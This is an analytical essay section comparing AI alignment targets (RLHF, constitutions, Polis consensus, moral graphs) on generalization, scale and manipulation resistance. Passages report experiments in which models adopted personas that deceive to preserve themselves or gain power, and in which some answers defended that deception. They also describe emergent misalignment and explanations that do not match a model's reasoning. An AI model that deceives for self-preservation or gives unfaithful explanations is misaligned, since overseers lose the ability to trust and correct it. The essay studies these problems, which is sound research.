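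A more basic weakness is that a vague card would pass. A card called "Helping Well", with the single line "choices that lead to good outcomes", would fit a pregnant girl, a stubborn ten-year-old and a question about weapons equally well, so participants would pick it equally often in all three cases. The public's principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" would pass for the same reason. The test can detect a card that is too narrow, but not one that excludes nothing. Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they weren't approving everything, but they may have rejected cards because they liked them less than their own. The two percentages don't measure their reasons.

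A small change would separate general cards from vague ones. For each theme, someone who hasn't seen the cards would write two sets of new situations, one where a value of that kind ought to matter and one where it ought not. For example, "Igniting Curiosity" should matter for a girl who is bored by her piano lessons, but not for a man asking which of two pills he can take with alcohol. People would choose a general card only in the first set, a vague card in both, and a narrow card in neither. The researchers would also have to pick the cards at random rather than by similarity.

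The trial's test also left out the arrows, which distinguish a moral graph from a set of cards. Participants judged each card separately, so the test didn't show whether a ranking carries over to new situations. They had agreed that curiosity is wiser than discipline when a boy won't do his homework, though the order might well be reversed for a sergeant teaching recruits to handle live ammunition. The graph attaches a context to each arrow to keep a model from applying a ranking where it doesn't hold. But the model has to match a new situation to one of the contexts already in the graph, and the trial's contexts came from only three questions.

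### What trained models do in unfamiliar cases

Experiments on models provide some evidence about the other targets. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues tested a single principle about the good of humanity. Their results suggest that a broad principle guides behavior in cases nobody listed, while specific rules help where developers already know what worries them. The breadth that makes a short constitution a poor guide to particular replies would then help it generalize, although much of that generalization probably comes from the model's pre-training.

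A more recent experiment tested whether models that reason well about unfamiliar dilemmas also behave well. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Endo built a small preference dataset around one idea of moral maturity, the last of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which is guided by universal principles such as justice and human dignity. GPT-4o wrote 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese. Each model answered them, then rewrote its answers to fit the sixth stage, and experts checked the rewrites. Endo trained the models first to imitate the rewritten answers and then, using DPO, to prefer them to the originals.

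He then gave the models 20 new dilemmas, and two trained reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 6. The averages ranged from 4.5 to 5.1 before training and from 5.6 to 6.0 afterwards. GPT-4o improved in English as well as in Japanese, although the training dilemmas were all in Japanese. The 50 examples therefore generalized well, judging by what the models wrote about dilemmas.

For the second test, Endo wrote 40 prompts that gave the model a persona with permission to deceive to preserve itself or gain power, and reviewers counted how often the model went along. After training, GPT-4o's rate fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese and from 45% to 22.5% in English. The two Llama 3 models still complied 87.5% and 75% of the time. The larger Qwen 3 model's rate rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, which could be chance (p = 0.22), and some of its answers now defended deception as a means to a higher ethical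 purpose.

With only 40 prompts, even the fall in GPT-4o's English rate is borderline, because the same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.06. Endo also trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the other models with LoRA, a cheaper technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the difference may come from the technique rather than the model. All of these models would have passed a test that only had them discuss new dilemmas, so anyone testing generalization should also put the model in situations where following its values means giving something up.

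The result also fits the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found among five OpenAI models that share one Model Spec. The same target can generalize differently depending on the model that learns it, and it can generalize in a direction nobody wanted. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models fine-tuned on innocuous-looking data became harmful across a broad range of topics, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This matters for every target taught through examples, because someone who read the examples one by one would find nothing wrong with them.

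Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that AI systems working as alignment researchers developed fixes for ten alignment failures. The strongest fixes also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed for. But these were what Anthropic calls "well-characterized failures", meaning that people already knew what the model was doing wrong and could measure it. That is much easier than dealing with a situation nobody thought of.

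None of these experiments compares the targets directly. A fair comparison would train copies of one model on preference data, a constitution, a consensus list and a moral graph, then test all four on conversations from areas that none of the targets' makers had asked about.

### Models trained on values data

The moral graph has the least evidence of this kind, although there was a plan to gather it. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The most likely cause of failure, according to the proposal, was that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. The Meaning Alignment Institute released WiseLLama-8B and its training data in 2024, but notes on the model's page that no paper accompanies it.

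The institute built the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It collected and generated three types of questions, which it calls harmful, heavy and exploratory, and used a chain of prompts to generate the answers. Like Endo, it trained the model first to imitate such answers and then to prefer them. The model also learned to label passages of its own answers with the situation and the consideration behind them. In the example on the model's page, the situation is "forbidden thrills", the consideration is the feeling of being fully alive, and the passage recommends extreme sports.

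That example touches on a fault the institute found in its own data, which too often suggested rock climbing and skydiving as outlets for intensity, whatever the user's circumstances. The value of feeling fully alive would itself generalize, since it could lead a bored student to a climbing wall and a retired man with a bad hip to a choir. But a model learns from its training examples, and these tied the value to a few activities.

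The institute asked 78 crowd workers to judge answers to questions the model had not seen, and they found the model's answers more interesting and novel. The institute said this was by no means conclusive. Questions that are new to a model can still closely resemble the ones it trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations. And because the values came from a language model's reasoning and not from interviews, the result doesn't show whether values collected from the public would transfer.

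The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, describes the larger effort, fine-tuning an open model on a large synthetic moral graph, as funded and in progress. The institute's posts after December 2024, up to August 2025, cover other topics: a program to align AI together with the institutions around it, an economic mechanism for the period after human-level AI, and a call for testers for a social app.

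The Meaning Alignment Institute had a reason to think training was the hard part. Its older web page *Wise AI* reports that GPT-4 understood morally significant situations well but generally failed to respond to them appropriately. The institute wrote the test itself, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. But if newer models have the same gap, a better list of values would help less than a better way of getting models to act on them, and the six criteria mostly concern the list.

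### Values for people and values for machines

A value can also fail to transfer from a person to a machine. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the ideal role for an AI in therapy may not be that of a human therapist. Their interview asks how ChatGPT should respond, but the cards draw on the participant's own life, and the votes on wisdom are about a fictional human.

An AI's situation can differ greatly from a person's because the AI talks to so many people. A friend who recommends the same novel to everyone does no harm, but a chatbot that recommends it to a hundred million people changes what publishers print. No participant could have learned from experience how to handle that.

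Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, measured whether people hold machines to different standards. They recruited 1,002 American adults in August 2025 and preregistered their main analyses. Everyone read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners who would die if it hit a wall. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Chen and Xie randomly assigned whose conduct each participant judged, and asked whether switching the train was permissible and whether that person or machine should do it.

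| Whose conduct participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants answered about the same for the repairman and the robot, and the 5.6-point gap in the last column could be chance (p = 0.143). That is mildly reassuring for any method that collects values from people and gives them to a machine. But participants were 13.4 points less likely to say that engineers should program the robot to switch the train than to say that the robot should switch it (p = 0.001). Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter, more rule-based standards to whoever designs a machine. They suggest this is because a programmer has time to reflect and a person at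 the scene does not.

The data support a somewhat weaker claim. Judgments of the engineers and of the robot with visible engineers differ by only 1 to 3 points. Reminding people that somebody had designed the robot changed their judgments, and it mattered little whether they were judging the robot or its designers. The gap between the engineers and the repairman is also uncertain (p = 0.050 for permissibility and 0.058 for what they should do). Chen and Xie report ten pairwise comparisons between conditions, and only the 13.4-point gap clearly remains significant after correcting for that many. Most participants in every group still favored switching the train.

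Other studies, unlike this one, found that people want different things from humans and machines. Chen and Xie describe research on dividing scarce resources, where people wanted an AI to put fairness above total welfare more often than they wanted a human to. In dilemmas that require using one victim as a means to save the others, more people thought a robot should do it than thought a human should. So whether people hold machines to a different standard depends on the kind of decision, and findings about runaway trains may not apply to a parent asking about Ritalin.

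*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) comes closer to a situation where an AI gives advice. Participants read justifications for moral judgments, some written by people and some by GPT models, and said whether they agreed. In personal moral dilemmas they agreed more with the machine's justifications. But in every type of scenario, they agreed less with a justification when they believed a machine had written it. People can therefore endorse moral reasoning but object to it coming from an AI, and a vote on a story about a human will not record that objection.

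An organizer could cheaply test how much this matters by splitting the participants into three groups and asking the first what they would do themselves, the second what the AI should do, and the third what the company should train the AI to do. Only the third question is about the decision that an alignment target settles. Collective Constitutional AI asked for rules for a chatbot, which is closest to the second question. RLHF labelers also judge a machine's answers directly, so preference data has a small advantage over the moral graph on this point.

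### Whether any fixed target must fail

The objections so far concern particular targets, and better tests or more data might answer them. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that such improvements can't be enough for any method that represents human values as a formal object and optimizes a model toward it. He discusses RLHF, Constitutional AI and two older approaches that infer a person's goals from behavior. But Polis lists and moral graphs are formal objects of the same kind, so his argument, if sound, applies to them too.

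Spizzirri's argument has three premises. The first comes from David Hume, who observed that facts alone never establish what ought to be done. A record that someone preferred answer A may reflect a deep conviction, a whim or a misreading, and collecting more such records won't settle which it was. The second comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A scoring rule still has to rank outcomes, so it must weigh those values arbitrarily or leave something out. Only the third premise bears directly on generalization. In what Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, an AI system changes the world it works in, which changes the meaning of the concepts in its target.

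His best example is transparency. Developers train a model to explain its reasoning clearly, and it becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" can now mean either that an explanation is clear or that it is accurate, and the target doesn't specify which, because nobody needed the distinction when writing it. New human ratings don't help either, since raters can't reliably see the difference.

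Spizzirri adds that the three problems block each other's solutions. Learning values from data works only if the data converge, which plural values prevent. Weighing plural values requires a basis for the weights, which data can't supply. Any solution to both goes out of date once the concepts shift. He argues that developers who keep updating the target only make it "a moving trap".

The premises aren't equally strong. Hume's point is correct, but the people who build targets don't have to derive an "ought" from data alone. They can openly adopt a premise, such as that a model should act on values people endorse after reflection, and use data to find out which values those are. Spizzirri would say that this relocates the problem, and it does, but others can then dispute the stated premise. Berlin's point applies most strongly to RLHF, since a reward model gives every answer a single number,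 while a moral graph can leave two values unranked. Spizzirri replies that a system still has to choose when it acts, but so does a judge or a parent, and we don't normally conclude that they have no values.

The third premise is the strongest. It shows that a target nobody revises will eventually mislead, but not how soon or how badly. A moving trap may be tolerable if concepts shift over years and developers revise their documents every few months, but not if a capable system changes its surroundings within days. Spizzirri gives no way to estimate how fast concepts will shift, and that speed is the crux of his disagreement with people who favor updating.

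Spizzirri also claims that these methods produce only simulated values, which hold up in conditions like those of training and fail elsewhere. Endo's Llama and Qwen models seem to fit that claim. GPT-4o doesn't, because similar training on 50 dilemmas changed its behavior under prompts that pushed the other way, although 40 prompts are too few to refute a general claim. Spizzirri concludes only that RLHF and Constitutional AI make models safer but can't be the whole solution as systems gain capability and autonomy. He would rather create conditions in which a system develops values through interaction, but he admits that developers would still have to specify those conditions and that checking whether the resulting values are genuine would be at least as hard.

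The argument counts against all four targets, so it gives little help in choosing among them. But the targets differ in how they would be revised when a concept splits. Once someone notices the problem, a developer can add a sentence to a constitution in an afternoon. A consensus list needs another round of voting, and preference data need new comparisons from labelers who understand the new distinction.

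Klingefjord and colleagues have a more ambitious idea for extending the moral graph to situations people haven't met. A very capable AI could propose new values and arrows, and people would check each step by reading a story about it, as the participants did in 2023. However, the researchers say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway the people who judge it. Spizzirri's transparency example shows why this matters most in new situations. If the people checking can't tell a faithful explanation from a persuasive one, they will approve the wrong arrow, and asking more people won't fix it.

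## Scale: whether the target improves as more people take part

Klingefjord and colleagues call a target scalable if its values get better as more people take part. Extra participants can make a target more stable, so that a second consultation with different people would give much the same result. They can also contribute something it lacked, such as a consideration that only a nurse or the parent of a disabled child would have thought of. Any procedure that counts answers becomes more stable with more people, but a stable target can still be mediocre, so the criterion also requires the content to improve.

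To test whether more participants improve a target or only make it steadier, an evaluator could draw random groups of 100, 200 and 400 people from one pool, build a target from each group, and repeat the draw several times. If the larger groups' targets only resemble each other more closely, the extra people only made the target steadier. If judges who don't know the group sizes also prefer the guidance in the larger groups' targets, the procedure scales. The 2023 trial had enough participants for this test, but Klingefjord and colleagues instead tracked one card's rank as votes accumulated.

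### Voting and the average view

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that voting can't meet this criterion. As more people vote, organizers can collect less detail from each, so the largest votes offer a few prewritten options. The majority also outvotes the few people who know more, which pulls the result toward the average opinion. Organizers often respond by choosing experts in advance or giving extra weight to people with credentials, but then the process can't discover expertise that nobody had recognized. The researchers want a process closer to Wikipedia, where a large group works on a shared structure and eventually approves it.

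Their claim about voting is too strong. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, studied how often majorities answer yes-or-no questions correctly. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. Voting therefore improves a great deal with more voters if the question has a right answer and people tend to get it right. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

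This matters for the moral graph too, because a majority vote decides each of its arrows. Participants judge a story that sets out the reasoning, which may be easier to get right than choosing the best value from a list. In the survey after the trial, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. However, Condorcet's result assumes that voters make mistakes independently. Everyone who votes on a pair may be reacting to the same GPT-4 story, so if it misleads one reader, it will probably mislead others.

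### A worked PageRank example

PageRank is supposed to make the resulting values wiser as more people vote. Klingefjord and colleagues compare it to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the referrals, instead of asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

Suppose four cards apply to the parent whose son refuses Ritalin. P is about following medical advice, S about keeping the peace at school, Q about listening to the child, and R about helping the child and the doctor decide together. Participants have judged Q wiser than P, Q wiser than S, and R wiser than Q. With the usual factor of 0.85 and four cards, each card starts with 0.15/4 = 0.0375:

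rank(P) = rank(S) = 0.0375

rank(Q) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375) ≈ 0.101

rank(R) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.101 ≈ 0.124

Rescaled to add up to 1, the ranks are about 0.125 each for P and S, 0.338 for Q and 0.412 for R. R ranks highest with only one incoming arrow, whereas counting arrows would have picked Q, which has two.

Popularity still has some influence. R stays ahead with up to six cards pointing to Q, but a seventh would put Q first. R's lead also disappears if the factor is 0.5 or lower.

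R won because of a single arrow. In the 2023 trial, participants cast about 1,500 votes on arrows, so the 100 accepted pairs received at most about 15 votes each on average. If a bare majority is enough, a vote of eight to seven could have made R the winner. More participants would help, because each arrow would receive more votes.

### Whether "wiser than" carries over two steps

The example assumes that if Q is wiser than P and R is wiser than Q, then R is wiser than P in the same context. Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold for at least one step. They showed participants their own card in the finished graph, between a card that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their card's position was fair.

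That is evidence that people accept single arrows, but it doesn't test transitivity. A direct test would show card R, which is two arrows away from P, to the person who wrote P and ask them about that pair.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three cards X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and another Z, X, Y. Two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle of this kind in their graph and ignored its arrows when they ranked the cards. They call the graph coherent, but it has few arrows, and 100 arrows placed at random among 85 cards, in random directions, would form only about one cycle of three or four cards on average. Real arrows cluster among cards on the same theme, which makes cycles more likely,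 so finding only one is mildly encouraging.

### The "Informed Autonomy" result

The 2024 paper's direct evidence that the moral graph scales comes from the abortion question. According to its abstract, the process "often" brings expert values to the top without anyone defining who the experts are. To test this, the researchers treated relevant life experience as a sign of expertise. They used a language-model prompt to find transcripts in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The participants in the 60 transcripts found this way had produced 20 distinct values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of these conversations, or about 13.

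The researchers then traced that card's position as they counted more votes. It rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. This is the expected result if a large group can recognize a value that a small, experienced group holds.

But this is one card on one question, and there are other explanations. Participants voted on stories close to their own value, so those who had written "Informed Autonomy" were more likely than others to vote on the arrows around it, and the card may have risen partly on the votes of the experienced group. The order of the votes matters too, so the result would be more convincing if the same curve appeared after shuffling the participants many times. A card that climbs and then stays at the top also shows that the ranking settled, but a ranking could settle on a poor value too.

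Another problem is that the researchers treated the most popular value in the experienced group as the expert one, although 78% of the conversations didn't produce it. In the published interview, the woman who accepted the card "Religious Adherence" told the chatbot that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She seems to count as an expert by the same test, but her card gives very different guidance. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers traced all 20 values, compared them with equally common values from people without the experience, and repeated the comparison on questions such as caring for a parent with dementia.

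### Coverage and cost

The 85 cards form 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 pairs, and the 100 arrows cover 2.8% of them. Many of the missing pairs don't matter, since a card about a bored schoolboy will seldom compete with one about describing weapons. But if the cards were split evenly among the three questions and only pairs within a question counted, there would be about 1,160 pairs, and the arrows would still cover less than 9%. So for most pairs of values, the graph contains no direct judgment about which is wiser, and a model has to rely on PageRank or its own discretion.

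Adding people doesn't automatically increase the number of votes per pair of cards, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cards. The trial had 0.42 votes for every possible pair. Ten times as many participants would cast 15,000 votes, but if they also wrote ten times as many distinct cards, there would be about 361,000 pairs and only 0.04 votes for each. The number of votes per pair would hold steady if there were about 270 cards, and rise if there were fewer. Whether more participants help therefore depends on how soon they stop producing new values. The trial gives some reason for hope, since 97% of the 500 participants arrived at a card and merging reduced these to 85.

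GPT-4 proposes only pairs it rates as plausible, so participants never have to judge most of the possible pairs. This makes a large graph feasible but limits what additional people can contribute.

The interviews are expensive compared with a vote. Each uses about 35,000 tokens, so a million would use 35 billion. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is 35 cents a person, an expense Polis avoids because it needs no language model. The participant's time costs more. Huang and colleagues paid the people who rated their models at least $15.50 an hour, and at that rate the median 15-minute session costs about $3.90.

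### What pooling does to minority preferences

A company that hires more labelers gets steadier preference data. But if the new labelers come from the same population in the same proportions, the compromise between groups doesn't change. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when labelers differ and the reward model can't tell who they are, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula settles their disagreements by ranking answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of labelers who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for comparison.

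*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting wins in every pairwise comparison gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people rank blue first. Five million people in the same proportions would produce the same winner. Red is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. More oddly, blue would win 3 to 2 if green were removed, so the outcome depends on which other answers the model happened to write.

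Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers who mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of customers are slightly annoyed by the information, losing 1 unit each, and 20% gain 10 units each, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. If the 20% gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4. Both populations make the same choices when comparing answers, so no algorithm could use those choices to tell the two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer is best on average. They also warn that a system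 that favored whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

A moral graph only partly avoids this problem, because its votes don't record intensity either. But low-income students could explain in an interview why the grant matters, and a story could present that reason to the majority. The students would still depend on the majority finding it persuasive.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, a model trained by RLHF affects people's welfare, on average, as if it answered each question by drawing a labeler at random and following that person's choice. A group that supplies 5% of the labels therefore determines the answer in 5% of the draws, however many people the company hires. They assume that users' questions resemble the training questions and that a fixed set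 of features captures people's preferences. The model they analyze also varies its answers, and one that always chose the highest-scoring answer could give a small group less influence than its share of the labels.

They then estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Both RLHF and maximizing average welfare left some of them worse off than if the model had picked between the two answers at random. A third method guaranteed everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. This removed the worst harms, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose, because meeting the demands of a few people made everyone else worse off.

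That remedy requires a company to record who made each comparison, and it has other drawbacks. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a training method that skips the reward model, as DPO does, can reach the right compromise only if it uses only the comparisons on which all types of labeler agree. Each new type of labeler would then tend to shrink the usable share of the data. Training separate reward models avoids discarding data, but the company has to train and store them all.

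Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need to know who the labelers are. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that people disagreed about it. Half of the comparisons used to train it rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A version that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would protect a minority of labelers. Judging answers by the bottom of their range also favors those that nobody strongly dislikes, which is how vague statements win in Polis.

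A company can lose information through the way it asks for judgments, and adding more people won't restore it. In the data behind *Hidden Consensus* (2026), people who marked several responses as acceptable often chose ones that a majority also accepted. Keeping only the single winner discarded four out of five acceptances for one of the responses. Majority votes on safety can also lose information. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups had their own rules that caught content they considered unsafe but the majority had labeled safe. The paper proposes adding these rules to the majority's. Since the rules can only make content count as more unsafe, each added group would make the system more cautious.

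Recruiting more people from an underrepresented group may not be enough either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that the number of annotators from a group didn't predict how closely models' judgments matched that group's. Models from different organizations showed nearly identical gaps, which suggests the bias comes from pre-training. The study covers only moderation, and reward models may respond better to new data. Still, the size and variety of a company's labeling pool don't prove that its model has learned from everyone in it.

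### Polis and constitutions

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants cast an average of about 34 votes each, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The average participant therefore voted on one statement in eight, and each statement received about 139 votes. If ten times as many people submitted ten times as many statements, each statement would still get about 139 votes, but a participant would vote on only one in eighty.

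This thinning matters because the software sorts people into opinion groups by comparing their votes. If it showed statements at random, two participants would have about four statements in common in the actual consultation and usually none in the larger one. Because Polis fills in missing votes with averages, the map of opinion would consist almost entirely of filled-in values. Moderators would also have to read more than 11,000 submissions. An organizer can avoid these problems by closing submissions early and letting later participants only vote. The scores then get steadier as more people vote, but later participants can't add new statements.

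Huang and colleagues limited the constitution to 95 ideas, partly to reduce the risk of training problems. If ten times as many statements competed for the same places, the consensus score needed for inclusion would rise above 0.723. Since that score favors vague statements, the larger consultation could well produce a vaguer constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues warn about this drift toward the average, although here the fixed length would partly cause it. As an alternative, Huang and colleagues mention keeping every statement and using the high-scoring ones more often in training.

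A constitution written by a company's staff doesn't depend on public participation, so turnout doesn't make it better or worse. By this criterion's definition, it doesn't scale. It can still grow more detailed, as OpenAI's Model Spec has. More outside readers could help by reporting contradictions or unfamiliar cases, but the staff would decide what to do with the reports. Not scaling is a weakness only if the public knows things about good behavior that the staff don't, or if people won't accept a target they had no part in making.

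### Public aims and expert rules

In a rival proposal, *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) ask the public about objectives and have experts write the rules for reaching them. They argue that people who judge a model's answers mix up what they want to happen with what they predict an answer will cause. For example, Alice wants a user in a health crisis to survive but may prefer a harmful answer because she lacks medical training. Asking a million people like Alice would give a more stable result but wouldn't correct the mistake.

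They tried this on three kinds of mental health question, with about 600 Americans and 7 mental health experts. Roughly 300 people discussed what the model should achieve, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that drew support across different parts of the population. The experts revised the drafts in a two-hour workshop, and another 300 people voted. They kept an objective if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment. The final sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support, and at least 92% in every segment by age, party, religion and other characteristics. An earlier process, in which the public voted on a whole policy for mental health questions, got 76% support.

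The experts then produced 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question and rated whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A language model scored answers by how well they followed the rules, with more weight on rules the experts rated as more helpful. On 65 test answers, these scores correlated closely with experts' ratings (*r* = 0.84). This shows that the rules captured expert judgment, but the study didn't measure whether users were better off.

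More participants would add little. With 300 voters the margin of error is already about 2 points, and 3,000 would reduce it to less than 1. The detail comes from the experts, so the method doesn't meet the criterion as Klingefjord and colleagues define it. But it addresses the practical worry behind the criterion, since mass participation wouldn't make the target worse.

The two teams also mean different things by expertise. For Konya and colleagues it is professional knowledge of what works, and for Klingefjord and colleagues it can be the experience of having faced the decision. The division of labor suits mental health because almost everyone wants a user in crisis to survive, and people mostly disagree about how to help. It doesn't suit the abortion question, because the public disagrees about the aim itself. Doctors can write rules about accurate medical information, but clinical training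 can't settle whether the chatbot should help the girl follow her faith or make up her own mind.

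## Manipulation resistance: whether an interested party can bend the target

A procedure that draws on more people also gives more people a chance to interfere with it. Klingefjord and colleagues want to keep out resourceful third parties, including tyrants who persuade or threaten, rich people who pay for changes, and factions that want their ideology built into the model. An evaluator also needs to consider people who aren't third parties, because some of them are among the best placed to manipulate a target.

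A participant can misreport their preferences to get a result they like better. An organized group can send many such participants, real or automated, and someone with money can pay the people who label, vote or write. The operator (the organization running the procedure) picks the questions and handles the answers. When a language model does part of the work, its tendencies shape the result even if nobody intends it. The table shows where each of these can affect the result.

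| Target | Participants and organized groups | Payers | Operator | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF preference data | Pick answers they don't prefer | Bribe labelers | Hires the labelers and writes their instructions | Writes the answers that labelers compare |
| Constitution | None | Press the writers for a change | Writes the principles | Applies the principles when comparing answers |
| Polis-style consensus | Vote dishonestly, repeatedly or in large numbers | Pay people to vote | Writes the opening statements, rejects submissions, rewords the winners | Applies the finished principles |
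| Moral graph | Describe values they don't hold, misjudge stories | Pay participants | Chooses the questions and writes the interviewer's prompts | Interviews people, writes and merges cards, proposes pairs, writes stories |

Klingefjord and colleagues mark RLHF down because somebody could bribe the labelers or change the political climate they live in. Changing the political climate also works against any other procedure that asks people for their views, including the moral graph.

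### From bribery to slogans

Klingefjord and colleagues test only one of these threats, ideological persuasion. A footnote limits even that to well-meaning people, such as someone who repeats a slogan about an issue they haven't thought much about. That person has no plan or resources for manipulating the target, though they may have listened to someone who did.

To test this, the researchers had a language model read each participant's first message and rate how ideological it was, from 1 to 5. The prompt counted a message as ideological if it echoed political slogans, passed strong judgment on other people's lives or tried to persuade the reader. They sorted the participants into three groups by rating and looked at whether they agreed, in a survey, that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Most participants agreed, and their answers didn't correlate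 with the ratings.

This result measures satisfaction, and it addresses a real worry that strongly committed people would feel the chatbot was trying to convert them. But nobody in the trial tried to manipulate the graph, so the result can't show that an attempt would fail. A campaigner who had planted a card would also report that it expressed what they cared about. And since 89.1% of all participants felt well represented, there was little dissatisfaction for the ratings to predict.

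A real test would include an attack. Organizers could run the procedure with several samples of 500 people and secretly promise 25 participants in some of those samples a bonus if a particular card wins. The runs without a bonus would show how much the winner changes by chance. By varying the number of paid participants, the organizers could estimate the cost of buying a result.

Klingefjord and colleagues give a reason to expect an attack to be difficult. People learn what to pay attention to by living according to a value, so someone can't easily learn from a rousing speech how to describe a value they have never acted on. This is plausible for someone repeating a slogan from a rally, but less so for someone who prepares, because the interviewer asks a few predictable kinds of question and a language model can now write a moving personal story on request. The argument also doesn't apply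 to the votes on stories, where an attacker only has to answer yes.

### The interview with a Christian participant

Klingefjord and colleagues publish the full interview that produced the card "Religious Adherence". Their prompt rated the interviewed woman's first message the most ideological on the abortion question. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she described her own pregnancy scare in college and said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind.

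She would accept the card only for Christian users because, she explained, encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. This was misleading, because the procedure is meant to build one target out of everyone's cards, and the graph chooses a card by context, not by who wrote it. She still refused. The chatbot then asked whether the card would suit her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." It thanked her and ended the interview. She had therefore conditionally approved the card for her own conversations, but the procedure doesn't use cards that way.

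There is a good case for taking the ideology out of her answer, because a chatbot that told every frightened girl what Jesus wants would serve many of them badly. The card also records something she cares about, since she said she turns to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

But her first message went beyond a slogan by claiming that the unborn child has a soul and feels pain. Concern for that child would count as a value under the paper's definition, because she uses it to make choices and doesn't treat it as a means to something else. None of the four lines on the card mentions the child. The winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", is even further from her position. Under that card, ChatGPT is meant to consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience, but someone who thinks abortion is murder doesn't think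 that conscience settles the matter.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that people endorse the result. According to an appendix, 89% of participants with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value over their own. The main text reports a weaker finding, that the 89% agreed their own card had a fair place in the graph. Neither passage gives a separate figure for participants who began with an ideological answer, so we can't tell how many people like this woman agreed.

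Removing ideology protects the target if it removes slogans from all sides equally. If the interviewer's prompts make some moral claims harder to record than others, the operator has bent the target, perhaps without noticing. An evaluator could check by showing finished cards to readers who haven't seen the interviews and asking them to guess whether each author was for or against abortion. If readers can recognize one side's cards but not the other's, the interviewer is removing more of what the side they can't recognize said.

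### Stories written by GPT-4

The model's tendencies can also influence the graph through the stories that participants judge, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they don't know how strong this effect is.

The stories are slanted toward the second value. GPT-4 first writes what both values were really about, then what the person has come to understand about the first value, and then how the items on the old card apply to the new one. Each step assumes that the person learned something by moving to the second value. A participant can reject the story, but isn't shown an equally skillful one in which somebody moves the other way.

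Organizers could have GPT-4 write a story for each direction of every pair and show the two stories to different participants at random. If majorities approve both the move from discipline to curiosity and the reverse, the arrow's direction depends on which story the model wrote. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. The model would then no longer write the stories, but somebody would still choose which ones to show.

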